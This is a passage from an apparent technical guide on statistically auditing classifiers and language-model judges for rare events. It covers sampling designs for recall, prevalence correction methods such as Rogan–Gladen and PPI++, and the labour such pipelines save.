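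Webber tested several ways of calculating intervals for recall and found that the usual one, based on a normal curve, often excluded the true value. The best method first treats each group as if people had already seen half an event and half a non-event. It combines this with the actual sample, simulates many possible numbers of events in each group, and takes the interval from the resulting recall values. For a clean audit of 1,000 items from the archive, the interval is roughly 38% to 100%. Averaged over many collections, such intervals include the true recall about as often as they should, but this doesn't hold for every individual collection.

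### How much stratifying saves in practice

The best division of the checks gives each stratum a number proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of items in the stratum and *p* is the fraction that are events. In the archive, this means about 290 checks in the next 4,000 items and 710 in the rest, so most checks would go to the lowest-ranked items even if the true rates were known. When the rates are unknown, people can first estimate them from a small pilot sample of each stratum.

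Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this approach on online comments. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but does not define "accuracy". Wei and colleagues argue for using precision and recall. They applied a simple filter to 1.7 million comments, removing any that contained at least one of ten keywords. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, but it caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

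They also calculated that estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 20% of its true value by random sampling, with 95% confidence, takes about 96,000 labels. Missed events in the archive are half as common. Even allowing for the archive's limited size, people would have to check about 65,000 of the 99,000 unflagged items to get an equally precise estimate.

Wei and colleagues grouped items into strata by a trained classifier's scores and used a pilot sample to decide how many to label in each stratum. They needed as few as half the labels that random sampling would require. On six Reddit forums, where 1.5–7% of the visible comments were personal attacks, the method saved 15–42% of the labels. Estimated recall ranged from 10% on a politics forum to 84% on a legal advice forum. These recall estimates are upper limits, because the team couldn't see the removed comments and counted every removal as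 a personal attack.

Their test with rarer events resembles the archive more closely. Dividing the comments into more strata no longer helped, because each pilot sample became too small to estimate how common toxic comments were. The same would happen in the archive, where a pilot of 50 items from the 4,000 below the threshold would contain no events 60% of the time, and one from the last 95,000 would almost never contain any.

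A larger gain comes from the Reserve Bank of Australia, whose staff built a tool to search notes from about 22,000 interviews with firms. Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, simulated an audit of the tool's labels for paragraphs about wages. About 7% of the paragraphs received this label. With 600 random checks, the standard error of recall was 0.034. With 60 checks in each of ten score bands, it was 0.014, a gain that would otherwise take about six times as many checks. (The paper labels these figures as variances, but 0.034 is what the standard error should be for a recall of 95% and some 42 positive paragraphs.)

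The simulation used estimated rates for each score band, with almost no wage paragraphs among the low scores. A real audit can't assume this. The lowest band held about 70% of the 400,000 simulated paragraphs, and if an audit checked 60 of them and found no wage paragraphs, the band could still contain 14,000. Recall could then be about 62% rather than 95%. Stratifying therefore makes the estimate much more stable only if wage paragraphs are as rare among the low scores as they were in the simulation.

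### Giving each item its own chance of selection

Importance sampling takes the idea further and gives every item its own chance of selection. SUPG, the threshold-setting algorithm, samples in this way, and the same technique can measure a finished classifier. If a single draw picks an item with probability *q*, and there are *n* draws, then each event that people find counts as

1 ÷ (*n* × *q*)

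events, which makes the total right on average. Every item that might contain an event needs some chance of selection, however small, because no other item can stand in for those that have none.

The next table compares three ways to draw 1,000 unflagged items from the archive, assuming that the scores match the true rates in the two strata.

| Chance of selection | Draws from the next 4,000 | Draws from the last 95,000 | Weight of an event found in the last 95,000 | Standard error of the missed count |
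|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all items | 40 | 960 | 99 | 70 |
| Proportional to the square root of the score | 290 | 710 | 134 | 43 |
| Proportional to the score | 800 | 200 | 475 | 70 |

The first and third methods have the same standard error, even though the first finds one missed event every two audits and the third finds about eight per audit. With the third method, one audit in 50 includes an event from the bottom of the ranking, and that event alone adds 475 to the estimate.

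Errors in the scores make this worse. Suppose the classifier gives one of the ten lowest-scoring events a score a hundred times smaller than its neighbours'. Square-root sampling is then ten times less likely to select it than its neighbours, and if selected, it counts as about 1,340 events. The estimate of recall then falls from about 79% to 10%. This happens in fewer than one audit in a thousand, and in all the others the event adds nothing to the count. The count is correct on average over all possible audits, but a project runs only one, which will almost certainly leave this event out.

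SUPG limits the damage from bad scores by spreading a tenth of the selection probability evenly over all items. In this audit, each event would then count for at most 990 in the estimate. Spreading half of the probability evenly would lower that limit to 198. A larger even share protects better against bad scores but saves less work when the scores are good.

### Adapting the sample, and the measured savings

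Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show why random sampling is so expensive for recall in particular. The number of random labels required for a standard error of *w* is

recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (*w*² × prevalence)

The formula for estimating accuracy doesn't include prevalence, because every checked item can be used in the estimate. Recall can be estimated only from the events among the checked items, so for the archive, estimating it with a standard error of ten percentage points takes about 9,400 random labels, which would include about 19 events.

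Their alternative updates the selection probabilities as labels come in. The program starts from the classifier's scores and selects a small batch for people to label. It then uses the labels to re-estimate how common events are at each score level, chooses new selection probabilities and draws the next batch. It weights each label using the probabilities that applied when it drew the item, so early labels remain usable after the probabilities change.

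Marchant and Rubinstein compared methods for estimating the F1 score on seven data sets. After 2,000 labels, their method had the smallest error, or tied for it, on six of the seven. On one data set, which had 53,753 pairs of records and about 50 true matches, random and stratified sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times as large, so they would have needed roughly ten times as many labels to match it. The comparison puts stratified sampling at a disadvantage, though, because they allocated labels to strata in proportion to size, which leaves very few for the small strata where most events are. On data sets where the classifier's original scores were already accurate, adapting the sample brought little benefit over ordinary importance sampling.

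Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, aimed for much smaller budgets of fewer than 300 labels. Their program also works in rounds, and uses each round's labels to correct the classifier's scores, which are often poor estimates of probability for rare categories. It reached the same accuracy as competing methods with up to ten times fewer labels. With 100 labels, the standard error of the F1 score was about 0.07. Even labelling 50,000 randomly chosen images in full left a standard error of about 0.055, because they included only about 50 images of each category.

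Some of this gain comes from sampling only from the highest-scoring items, up to a few times the number that the classifier flags. The program extends this range in later rounds. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this may undersample missed events, but found that the reduction in variance far outweighed the bias.

In the archive, if people use all 1,000 checks on the 4,000 items just below the threshold and ignore the remaining 95,000, the standard error of the missed count falls from 44 to about 11. They overlook ten events, which raises estimated recall only from 75% to 79%. This estimate is far better than those from the previous designs. But if the ignored items contained 500 events instead of ten, the estimate would be the same, while true recall would be 22%. Leaving out the lowest-scoring items is reasonable for comparing two versions of a classifier, but it can't support a claim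 that few events are missing.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combine the two designs by fixing the number of labels in each stratum in advance and using importance sampling within it. All the labels come in one batch, which suits projects that send items to annotators together. The table gives each design's efficiency on three data sets. Efficiency is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the design, so an efficiency of 4 means that random sampling would need about four times as many labels to be as accurate.

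| Data and number of labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company data, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Company data, 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits, 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

Importance sampling alone can do worse than random sampling when the scores are a poor guide, as happened on the breast cancer data. Adding strata corrected this. On the company data, the two designs that use importance sampling performed too similarly to tell apart at 2,500 labels. An adaptive method did better still on the digits, with an efficiency of 10.31 at 100 labels.

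These figures are for the overall error rate, not recall. In the archive, 850 of the classifier's 900 errors are false alarms, so a design could measure the total very efficiently and still provide almost no information about the 50 missed events. The F1 results are more relevant to an audit, but F1 also depends on precision, which people can easily measure from the flagged items. Of the savings described here, only those from the central bank's simulation are for recall itself. Wei and colleagues measured the number of labels needed to estimate the rate of missed comments, from which recall can be calculated.

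Labels from an importance sample remain useful after a project changes its classifier. Poms and colleagues used samples chosen for one image classifier to evaluate two others, and the mean squared error of the estimates was at most twice what it was with samples chosen for the classifier being evaluated. All three classifiers were trained on the same images, so a very different classifier may need a new sample.

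### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second group. If a third of the marked animals turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about a third of the population. This method, called capture–recapture, also works with two detectors searching the same archive, and it doesn't require anyone to read a random sample of unflagged items.

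Suppose the original classifier finds 150 events and a second detector finds 60, 50 of which the classifier also found. People have confirmed all the events found by either one.

| | Second detector finds | Second detector misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier finds | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Classifier misses | 10 | unknown | unknown |

The second detector found 50 of the classifier's 150 events, or one third. If the two are independent, it should also have found one third of the events that the classifier missed. It found 10 of those, so there should be 30 in all, 20 of which neither detector found. The same reasoning gives a formula for the total:

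total events = 150 × 60 ÷ 50 = 180

The classifier's estimated recall is then 150 out of 180, or 83%. The archive contains 200 events, so the estimate of 180 is 20 too low. A standard 95% interval runs from about 163 to 196 and doesn't include the true number. The interval accounts for chance variation in the size of the overlap, but not for dependence between the detectors.

Events that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other, which is enough to produce the error. Suppose 100 of the 200 events are easy and 100 are hard. The classifier finds 85 easy events and 65 hard ones, and the second detector finds 55 easy events and 5 hard ones. Within each group, the two detectors are independent. Both find about 47 of the same easy events and 3 of the same hard ones, for a total of 50. If the events did not differ in difficulty, this overlap would be 45, and the formula would give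 the correct total of 200. The extra overlap makes the formula overestimate the share of events the classifier found.

In the extreme case, neither detector can find a certain kind of event. Adding 300 such events to the archive would leave the counts of 150, 60 and 50 unchanged, so the estimate would still be 180. The estimate can also be too high. If the detectors specialise in different kinds of event and have only 30 events in common, the formula gives 300.

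A second detector is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the first. A keyword search and a classifier trained on its results would be a bad pair, because both are likely to miss events that lack the keywords. With a third detector, one can estimate how strongly each pair's detections are correlated, but the estimate of missed events will still leave out those that all three miss for the same reason.

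Only a random sample is independent of every other detector by design. If people check 1,000 random items from the whole archive as the second catch, every kind of event has a chance of being included, but the sample contains only two events on average, and the method becomes an ordinary audit. A second classifier finds many more events. It can't give a lower limit on the first classifier's recall unless we assume the two are independent, but it does give an upper limit. The 10 events that only the second classifier found are real, so the first classifier's recall is at most 150 out of 160, or 94%.

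## Estimating how often the event occurs

A project that only needs to know how common the event is can estimate prevalence from a sample, without locating most of the 200 events. The flag rate is the easiest figure to report, but in the archive it is 1%, five times the true prevalence of 0.2%. It is also a poor guide to change, because most flags are false alarms. If the number of events doubled to 400, the flag rate would rise only from 1.00% to 1.15%. It would rise by the same amount if the number of events stayed the same and the false positive rate went from 0.85% to 1.00%.

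### Correcting the flag rate

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for disease surveys that rely on an imperfect test. It solves the flag-rate formula for prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

With the archive's true recall of 75% and specificity of 99.15%, this gives the right answer, 0.2%. But a real project has to estimate both rates, and the numerator is the small difference between the flag rate (1%) and the false positive rate (0.85%), so a slight error in specificity can change the result greatly. The table uses an assumed recall of 75% throughout.

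| Assumed specificity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.14% |
| 99.0% | 0% |
| 99.15% (true value) | 0.20% |
| 99.3% | 0.40% |
| 99.5% | 0.67% |

Errors in the assumed recall affect the estimate much less. Assuming a recall of 50% instead of 75% moves the estimate only to 0.30%, and assuming 100% moves it to 0.15%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) show for a related estimator that, when events are rare, an error in the assumed false positive rate causes far more bias than an equal error in recall. The ratio of the two biases is (1 − prevalence) to prevalence, or about 500 to one in the archive, and the same ratio applies to the Rogan–Gladen formula.

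Suppose people label 1,000 random items to measure the classifier's error rates. About 998 of the items are event-free, and the classifier flags eight or nine of those. The standard error of the specificity estimate is then about 0.29 percentage points. In about a third of such samples, the false-alarm rate is at least as high as the rate of flags in the whole archive, so the estimated prevalence is zero or negative. About 13% of samples contain no events, so they provide no estimate of recall.

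Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a large-sample formula for the correction's standard error. With 1,000 labels from the archive, the standard error is 0.40 percentage points, twice the prevalence. With 200 labels it would be about 0.90 points, larger than the 0.8-point error of the raw flag rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists had already found that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the uncorrected one.

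### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating recall and specificity. It starts with the classifier's average label over all items, counting a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, and corrects it using a random sample that people have labelled:

prevalence = classifier's average over all items + average of (human label − classifier's label) in the sample

The estimate is correct on average for any sample size, however bad the classifier is, but individual estimates can vary widely. Suppose two projects each label 1,000 random items from the archive and each find two events. The classifier flagged seven items in the first sample and twelve in the second, which is ordinary variation around the expected ten. The first project's estimate is 1.0% + (2 − 7) ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%, and the second's is 1.0% + (2 − 12) ÷ 1,000 = 0%. Without the classifier, both would have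 estimated 0.2%.

Plain PPI has a standard error of about 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.14 for the human labels alone. Its error is larger because the variance of the correction term depends on the number of items the classifier gets wrong, which is 900 in this archive (850 false alarms and 50 misses), while the variance of the average human label depends on the number of events, which is 200. Plain PPI is generally less precise than the human labels alone when the classifier makes more errors than there are events.

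A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the classifier an adjustable weight, λ:

prevalence = human average in the sample + λ × (classifier's average over all items − classifier's average in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 gives the human average. In a large archive, the best weight under Chen and colleagues' formula is nearly the share of flagged items that are events minus the share of unflagged items that are events. Here that is 15% − 0.05%, or about 0.15. An extra flagged item in the sample is only about 15% likely to be an event, so it should move the estimate by about 15% of an event. With this weight, the two projects' estimates become 0.24% and 0.17%, and the standard error falls to about 0.13 percentage points, which is hardly better than with human labels alone.

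Chen and colleagues prove that when both the classifier and the human give yes-or-no labels, no standard method can do better than PPI++ in large random samples. A second method does equally well and may be easier to understand. It multiplies the share of items the classifier flags by the event rate among flagged items in the sample (the precision), does the same for the unflagged items, and adds the two results. The Begg–Greenes correction for recall uses the same quantities.

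### Why the classifier helps so little

Shen and colleagues express the benefit of the classifier's labels in terms of ρ², the squared correlation between those labels and the human ones. When unlabelled items greatly outnumber labelled ones, PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction close to ρ², compared with averaging the human labels alone. For rare events, ρ² is approximately recall times precision. In the archive this is 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11%, so combining 1,000 human labels with the classifier's gives about the same variance as using 1,120 human labels alone.

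The next table shows results for the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, on archives with different prevalences. The last column shows how many human labels, used alone, would match 1,000 human labels used with PPI++.

| Prevalence | Precision | ρ² | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.58 | 2,370 |
| 10% | 91% | 0.65 | 2,820 |
| 1% | 47% | 0.35 | 1,520 |
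| 0.2% | 15% | 0.11 | 1,120 |
| 0.02% | 1.7% | 0.01 | 1,010 |

When false alarms outnumber real events, precision is below 50%, so the classifier can't halve the number of human labels a random sample needs. Higher recall would help only a little, because even with 100% recall at the same false positive rate, ρ² in the archive would be about 0.19. Reducing the false positive rate would help much more. A tenth as many false alarms (85 instead of 850) would raise precision to 64% and ρ² to about 0.48.

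### Choosing which items to label

The classifier is far more useful for choosing which items people label. A random sample of 1,000 items includes only about ten flagged ones, which leaves precision very uncertain. If people instead check all 1,000 flagged items, they establish that the archive contains at least 150 events, and only the number of missed events remains uncertain.

| Human checks | Method | Standard error, percentage points |
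|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | Rogan–Gladen | 0.40 |
| 1,000 at random | Plain PPI | 0.30 |
| 1,000 at random | Human labels alone | 0.14 |
| 1,000 at random | PPI++ | 0.13 |
| 2,000 at random | Human labels alone | 0.10 |
| 2,000 at random | PPI++ | 0.09 |
| All 1,000 flagged and 1,000 random unflagged | Confirmed events plus estimated misses | 0.07 |

A purely random sample would need about 4,000 checks to match the last row. Taking more of the unflagged sample from higher-scoring items, as in the stratified audit of missed events, reduces the standard error further, to about 0.04.

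Even 0.07 percentage points is a third of the true prevalence. The estimate is 0.15% if the audit finds no missed events, 0.25% if it finds one, and 0.35% if it finds two. If it finds none, the upper limit of 297 missed events means prevalence could be anywhere from 0.15% to about 0.45%. This range is wide, but it excludes the 1% that the flag rate suggests.

### What tests on language-model judges found

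Several 2026 papers test these methods on language-model judges, which often label far more outputs than people can check. Chen and colleagues simulated datasets of 2,000 items, with human labels for 20, 100 or 200 of them. The judges' recall and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%, and prevalence from 10% to 90%.

The uncorrected judge average was biased in most settings, and its 90% confidence intervals often missed the true value. The corrected methods' intervals included it about as often as they should. Rogan–Gladen intervals were wider than necessary when there were few labels, and with the weakest judge they were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI intervals.

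The same ranking held for real data, in which people had compared answers from Claude Opus 4 with those from three other models. The true win rates were between 45% and 52%. Chen and colleagues used human verdicts on a tenth of the comparisons and judge verdicts on the rest:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, percentage points | How often it included the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the judge and models |
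| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 | 100% |
| Plain PPI | 35–44 | Slightly over 90% |
| PPI++ | 27–30 | About 90% |

These judges were poor. PPI++ corrected their bias, but there is no sign that using them reduced the number of human labels needed, since an ordinary confidence interval from the 41–49 human labels alone would be only about 23–26 points wide.

Shen and colleagues try to improve the estimate by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible values. Their method uses the human labels to calculate a range for recall and another for the false positive rate. It then finds the prevalence, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the labels. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the unrestricted methods. When the method also grouped items by the judge's confidence, the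 error was up to about 30% lower than with the strongest alternative.

The ranges would be of little use for the archive. If a random sample contained eight false alarms among 998 event-free items, the method's default range for the false positive rate would be about 0.6% to 1.25%. With a flag rate of 1%, the prevalence could then be anywhere from zero to nearly 0.6%. Shen and colleagues warn that a sample with very few events may not be enough to estimate the judge's error rates precisely.

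These results provide little evidence about events as rare as the archive's. The lowest prevalence in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10%, and the failure rates in Shen and colleagues' main simulations were 40–60%. The variance formulas still apply at the archive's prevalence of 0.2%, but the intervals may not keep their good coverage. In the archive, the usual 95% interval from 1,000 random human labels would include the true prevalence only about 86% of the time. The main reason is that 13% of samples would contain no events, and the formula then gives an estimate of zero with no margin of error. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

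Fiedler examines the effect of saving human labels by measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for another. In one test, two judges marked biology answers from two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. PPI++, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

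Fiedler recommends checking a judge's Youden's *J*, which is recall plus specificity minus one, before trusting any corrected estimate. *J* is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so the correction becomes unstable when *J* is small. In the biology test, that judge's *J* was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, low enough to cast clear doubt on the corrected estimates. But a high *J* isn't enough for rare events. The archive's classifier has a *J* of 0.74, higher than either judge achieved in biology, and the correction still fails because the false positive rate is so close to the flag rate. A project with rare events should report both rates and the number of human labels behind them.

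### Looking at the estimate as labels arrive

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single analysis at a time chosen in advance. If a team estimates prevalence from new data each month and tests for a change at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes. Testing after every label can make false alarms even more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard test on a rolling window of recent scores each time a new score arrived, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

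Intervals that stay valid however often people check the results rely on the same kind of betting test that BARGAIN uses to set thresholds. Suppose people label random items one at a time and want to rule out a prevalence of 1% or more. They could start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.005 for each event-free item and by 0.505 for each event. They can check the stake after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 20, and the chance of wrongly ruling out a prevalence of 1% or more is at most 5%.

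This takes 601 labels with no events and about 880 with two. A larger bet could succeed after 299 event-free labels, close to the 300 that the rule of three requires, but the first event would reduce the stake to zero. A complete method makes similar bets against every possible prevalence, in both directions, and adjusts their size as labels arrive. At any moment, the interval contains every prevalence that the bets haven't ruled out.

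*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this with a rule for choosing which items people label. Several inexpensive judges score each item as it arrives, and the program then selects items at random for a person to label. Items whose human label is harder to predict from earlier results are more likely to be selected, and the program weights each human label to correct for this. For rare events, this selection rule is close to SUPG's square-root sampling. The guarantee doesn't depend on the judges being accurate, because every item's chance of selection is known.

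The method needed an average of 616 human labels to estimate the share of misinformation in a collection of news headlines with an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method needed 742. But 55% of these headlines were misinformation, and the true values in the paper's other tests were between 50% and 62%. The narrowest interval for the headlines was still about 7.6 points wide, which is useful for estimating a rate of 55% but would be of very little use for a rate of 0.2%.

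An interval that stays valid every time a team looks at the results is wider than an ordinary interval, which is valid only at the end. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, the first was about 5.4 points wide after 10,000 items and the second was 3.4. Narrowing an ordinary interval from 5.4 to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many labels. A team that will look only once should therefore use the ordinary interval.

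The method also assumes that human labels contain no errors and that prevalence stays constant. If reviewers mistakenly mark one in 1,000 event-free items as containing the event, the estimate for the archive approaches about 0.3% instead of 0.2%, however many items they label. If prevalence changes over time, the interval narrows around a mixture of old and new values.

### Telling a changed system from a changed judge

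When people monitor a system over time, a change in the flag rate may come from the system or from the judge. Companies that provide language models can update them without notice, and even a small change to the judge's instructions can alter its labels. Li proposes a way to separate changes in the system from changes in the judge, for products whose quality a language model scores continuously.

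Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items called anchors. The current judge re-scores randomly chosen anchors at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The items and human labels never change, so if the gap changes, the judge must have changed. A second betting test checks the scores of new items for a drop in quality. If only this second test raises an alarm, the method attributes the drop to the system. If the anchor test also raises one, either before the second test's alarm or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the drop to the judge.

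In Li's main experiment, the method reached the correct verdict in all 60 runs in which the judge was replaced with a different model version. Stricter judge instructions were harder to diagnose because they lowered the scores of new items and could set off the system alarm first. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. On a second data set, of text summaries, the stricter instructions changed the scores more, and all 240 verdicts were correct. The judge must re-score anchors often enough for the anchor test to work faster than the test it protects.

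Rare events make this harder. If the judge's false positive rate rises from 0.85% to 1.00%, the flag rate in the archive rises as much as it would if the number of events doubled, but the judge would flag only one or two more of 1,000 event-free anchors. A random set of 1,000 anchors would contain only about two events, too few to reveal a fall in recall. A project can add known events to the anchors and track recall separately, although events the classifier found earlier may be easier to detect than those it missed.

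Anchors also can't detect a change in the judge's accuracy caused by the system. A new version of the system may produce items that the same judge misreads more often, as happened with Gemma's biology answers. Suppose prevalence stays at 0.2%, but the judge's specificity is half a percentage point lower on the new version's output. The judge's flag rate would rise to 1.5%, and a Rogan–Gladen correction using the old error rates would put prevalence at about 0.87%. The judge's labels on the anchors would not change. Only human labels on a random sample of the new items would show that the judge had become less accurate and that the events had not become more common.

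An average over the whole system can also hide a change in one part of it. When Li simulated a fall in quality in one topic, a test on the overall average never detected it, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of the items. Separate tests for each topic detected it at the same budgets. But each topic contains fewer events than the whole system, so a project monitoring a rare event can't divide its data into many groups without leaving too few events in each to test.

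### Events that share a user or a task

The methods above treat items as independent, but events often come in clusters. A user who makes one unusual request may make several, and a badly designed task may cause the same failure on every attempt. For example, an archive might contain 20 items from each of 5,000 users, with all 200 events coming from 40 users who have five events each.

If people draw 1,000 items individually at random, the clusters don't affect the standard error for this archive, which is still 0.14 percentage points. Choosing 50 users and reading everything they produced may be easier, because people then learn the context only 50 times. This also gives 1,000 items, but the standard error rises to about 0.31 points. About two thirds of such samples include none of the 40 users with events, while only 13% of individually drawn samples contain no events.

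The usual formula for the increase in variance is

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of items per cluster and *r* is the correlation between items in the same cluster. With *m* = 20 and *r* about 0.21, the variance is about five times as large as it would be if the items were independent, so the 1,000 items give an estimate about as precise as 200 independent ones would.

Clusters also matter when people want to predict how often the event will occur with other users or tasks. Even if someone read all 100,000 items without error and found a prevalence of exactly 0.2%, the long-run rate among similar users would remain uncertain. Treating the items as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.17% to 0.23% for that rate. Treating the 5,000 users as independent instead widens it to about 0.14% to 0.26%, because the 200 events came from only 40 users.

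A project can calculate the wider interval by adding up each user's events and measuring how much these totals vary. It can also use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the estimate, as long as it draws whole users with all their items. Fiedler likewise draws each question together with both models' answers when comparing two models, but doesn't address other kinds of dependence between items. Gao and colleagues' guarantee also requires independent items. If one user's five events arrived in a row, the betting test would count them as five separate pieces of evidence.

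## How much labour the pipeline saves

The classifier reduces the reading needed to find 150 events in the archive by a factor of 75, but that figure counts only the checking of flagged items. A simple formula adds the other costs:

cost = set-up + *F* × *t* + *A* × *u* + computing

*F* is the number of flagged items that people check, and *t* is the time each one takes. *A* is the number of audited items, and *u* is the time each of those takes. Set-up covers writing and testing the rubric, and labelling enough examples to train the classifier.

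The cost of computing is often small enough to ignore, but it can exceed the cost of human checking. If a language model reads all 100,000 items at one cent each, the bill is $1,000, which would pay for 50 hours of checking at $20 an hour. Checking the 1,000 flagged items at one minute each takes only about 17 hours.

### The saving depends on the aim

Suppose that set-up takes 40 hours, every check takes one minute and computing is free. The table compares the pipeline with reading items at random to reach the same goal. The goals in the last two rows require 95% confidence.

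| Aim | Checks at random | Checks with the pipeline | Hours at random | Hours with the pipeline, including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 150 events | 75,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 57 |
| Estimate prevalence with a standard error of 0.044 percentage points | 9,300 | 2,000 | 155 | 73 |
| Show 80% recall | 84,000 | 24,500 | 1,400 | 450 |
| Show 99% recall | 99,600 | 94,000 | 1,660 | 1,610 |

For collecting events, the pipeline is still 22 times cheaper after set-up. Each event takes about 500 checks at random and seven with the classifier, so the 40 hours pay for themselves after about five events. (The gain in birds per labelled clip in the hummingbird search also leaves out set-up.)

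For measuring prevalence, the pipeline saves only about half the labour, because random sampling already takes fairly little. A project that could accept a standard error of 0.07 points would need 4,000 random checks, or 67 hours. The pipeline would take slightly longer, at 73 hours for 2,000 checks and the same set-up.

Confirming 80% recall takes about a third of the time it would take if annotators read items at random, but at 99% recall the saving almost disappears, because annotators would have to be confident that no more than two events remained unfound. The last ten events are scattered among 95,000 items, so annotators would have to read more than nine tenths of those items.

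Assuming one minute per check also overstates the saving if flagged items are harder to check than the rest. Suppose each flagged item takes five minutes and every other item takes ten seconds. Someone reading 75,000 random items would find about 750 of the five-minute items and need about 270 hours in total. Checking all 1,000 flagged items would take 83 hours, or 123 with set-up. The pipeline would then be about twice as fast as reading random items, rather than 22 times as fast.

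### Labels gained per human label

Some projects measure their savings by the number of labels the software supplied for each label a person supplied. *Semi-Automatic Construction of Subsea Inspection Datasets using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sampaio, 2020) uses this measure for about 457,000 frames, sampled at one per second from videos of undersea pipelines. The labels recorded whether a frame showed a pipe, whether the pipe had a feature of interest to an inspector, and which of five kinds the feature was, such as damage or an earlier repair.

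To find the frames with a pipe, a person first labelled 4,675 frames, and a neural network trained on them scored the rest. Sampaio set two thresholds using hand-labelled frames kept out of training. At least 99% of the frames above the upper threshold had to show a pipe, and fewer than 1% of the frames with a pipe could fall below the lower one. The network labelled the frames above the upper threshold or below the lower one, 89% of the frames in the first round. A person then labelled a sample of the remaining frames, and the cycle repeated. After nine rounds, people had labelled about 10,000 frames and the network about 448,000, or 45 for every human label. The ratio was about 26 to one for frames with a feature of interest and averaged 13 to one for the five kinds of feature.

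These ratios count wrong labels as well as right ones. When two other people checked a 1% sample of the automatic labels, they disagreed with 3.8% of those for one kind of feature and 94.5% of those for repairs, though some of the disagreement may come from different labelling criteria. The network marked a repair in 90% of the frames it labelled, compared with 17% of the hand-labelled frames. It supplied about 13 repair labels for every human one, but if the check is right, on average fewer than one of those 13 was correct. The ratio doesn't count the work of doing this check or correcting the labels. Still, a model trained on the data did better than one trained on the older hand-labelled set in 10 of 14 tests.

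A high ratio of automatic to human labels is even less informative when events are rare. Labelling the archive's 99,000 unflagged items as event-free gives 99 automatic labels for each of the 1,000 human ones. Of these automatic labels, 99.95% are correct. If the classifier had flagged 1,000 items at random, the ratio would be the same and 99.8% of the automatic labels would still be correct.

Sampaio also estimates that the method was 4.3 times as fast as the earlier manual labelling. This appears to be 20,270 frames per minute divided by 4,700, and both numbers are doubtful. The 4,700 includes frames that annotators skipped while browsing a video and never labelled. The 20,270 appears to average the network's speed (about 21,170 frames per minute) with the much lower human speed, weighted by the number of frames each labelled. This underweights the human part, which takes most of the time.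 If people label 4% of the frames at 43 per minute, their average in this project, and the network labels the rest, the combined speed is only about 1,000 frames per minute. That is roughly 20 times as fast as the earlier labelling without a purpose-built tool, but slower than browsing with one. Only some of the annotators timed their work.

### A shorter list that loses labels

Software can also save work by reducing the number of labels people have to consider. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *The Demon is in Ambiguity*, wanted to label each photograph with every action it showed, from a list of 504 verbs such as "climbing" and "weeping". A classifier first picked the 100 most likely verbs for each photograph. Other models then described the photograph, and a language model used the descriptions to rate how relevant each of the 100 verbs was.

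The team tested this on 500 photographs that experts had labelled from the full list:

| Stage | Verbs left per photograph | Share of the experts' labels kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 504 | 100% |
| After the classifier | 100 | 98% |
| After the language model | 21 | 85% |

The classifier removed four fifths of the list and lost 2% of the correct labels. The language model then removed four fifths of what remained, which raised the total loss to 15%. Annotators who saw only the final 21 verbs would have missed those labels even if they had made no mistakes. The finished collection has 25,200 photographs with an average of 4.7 labels each, so a 15% loss would have been roughly 18,000 labels.

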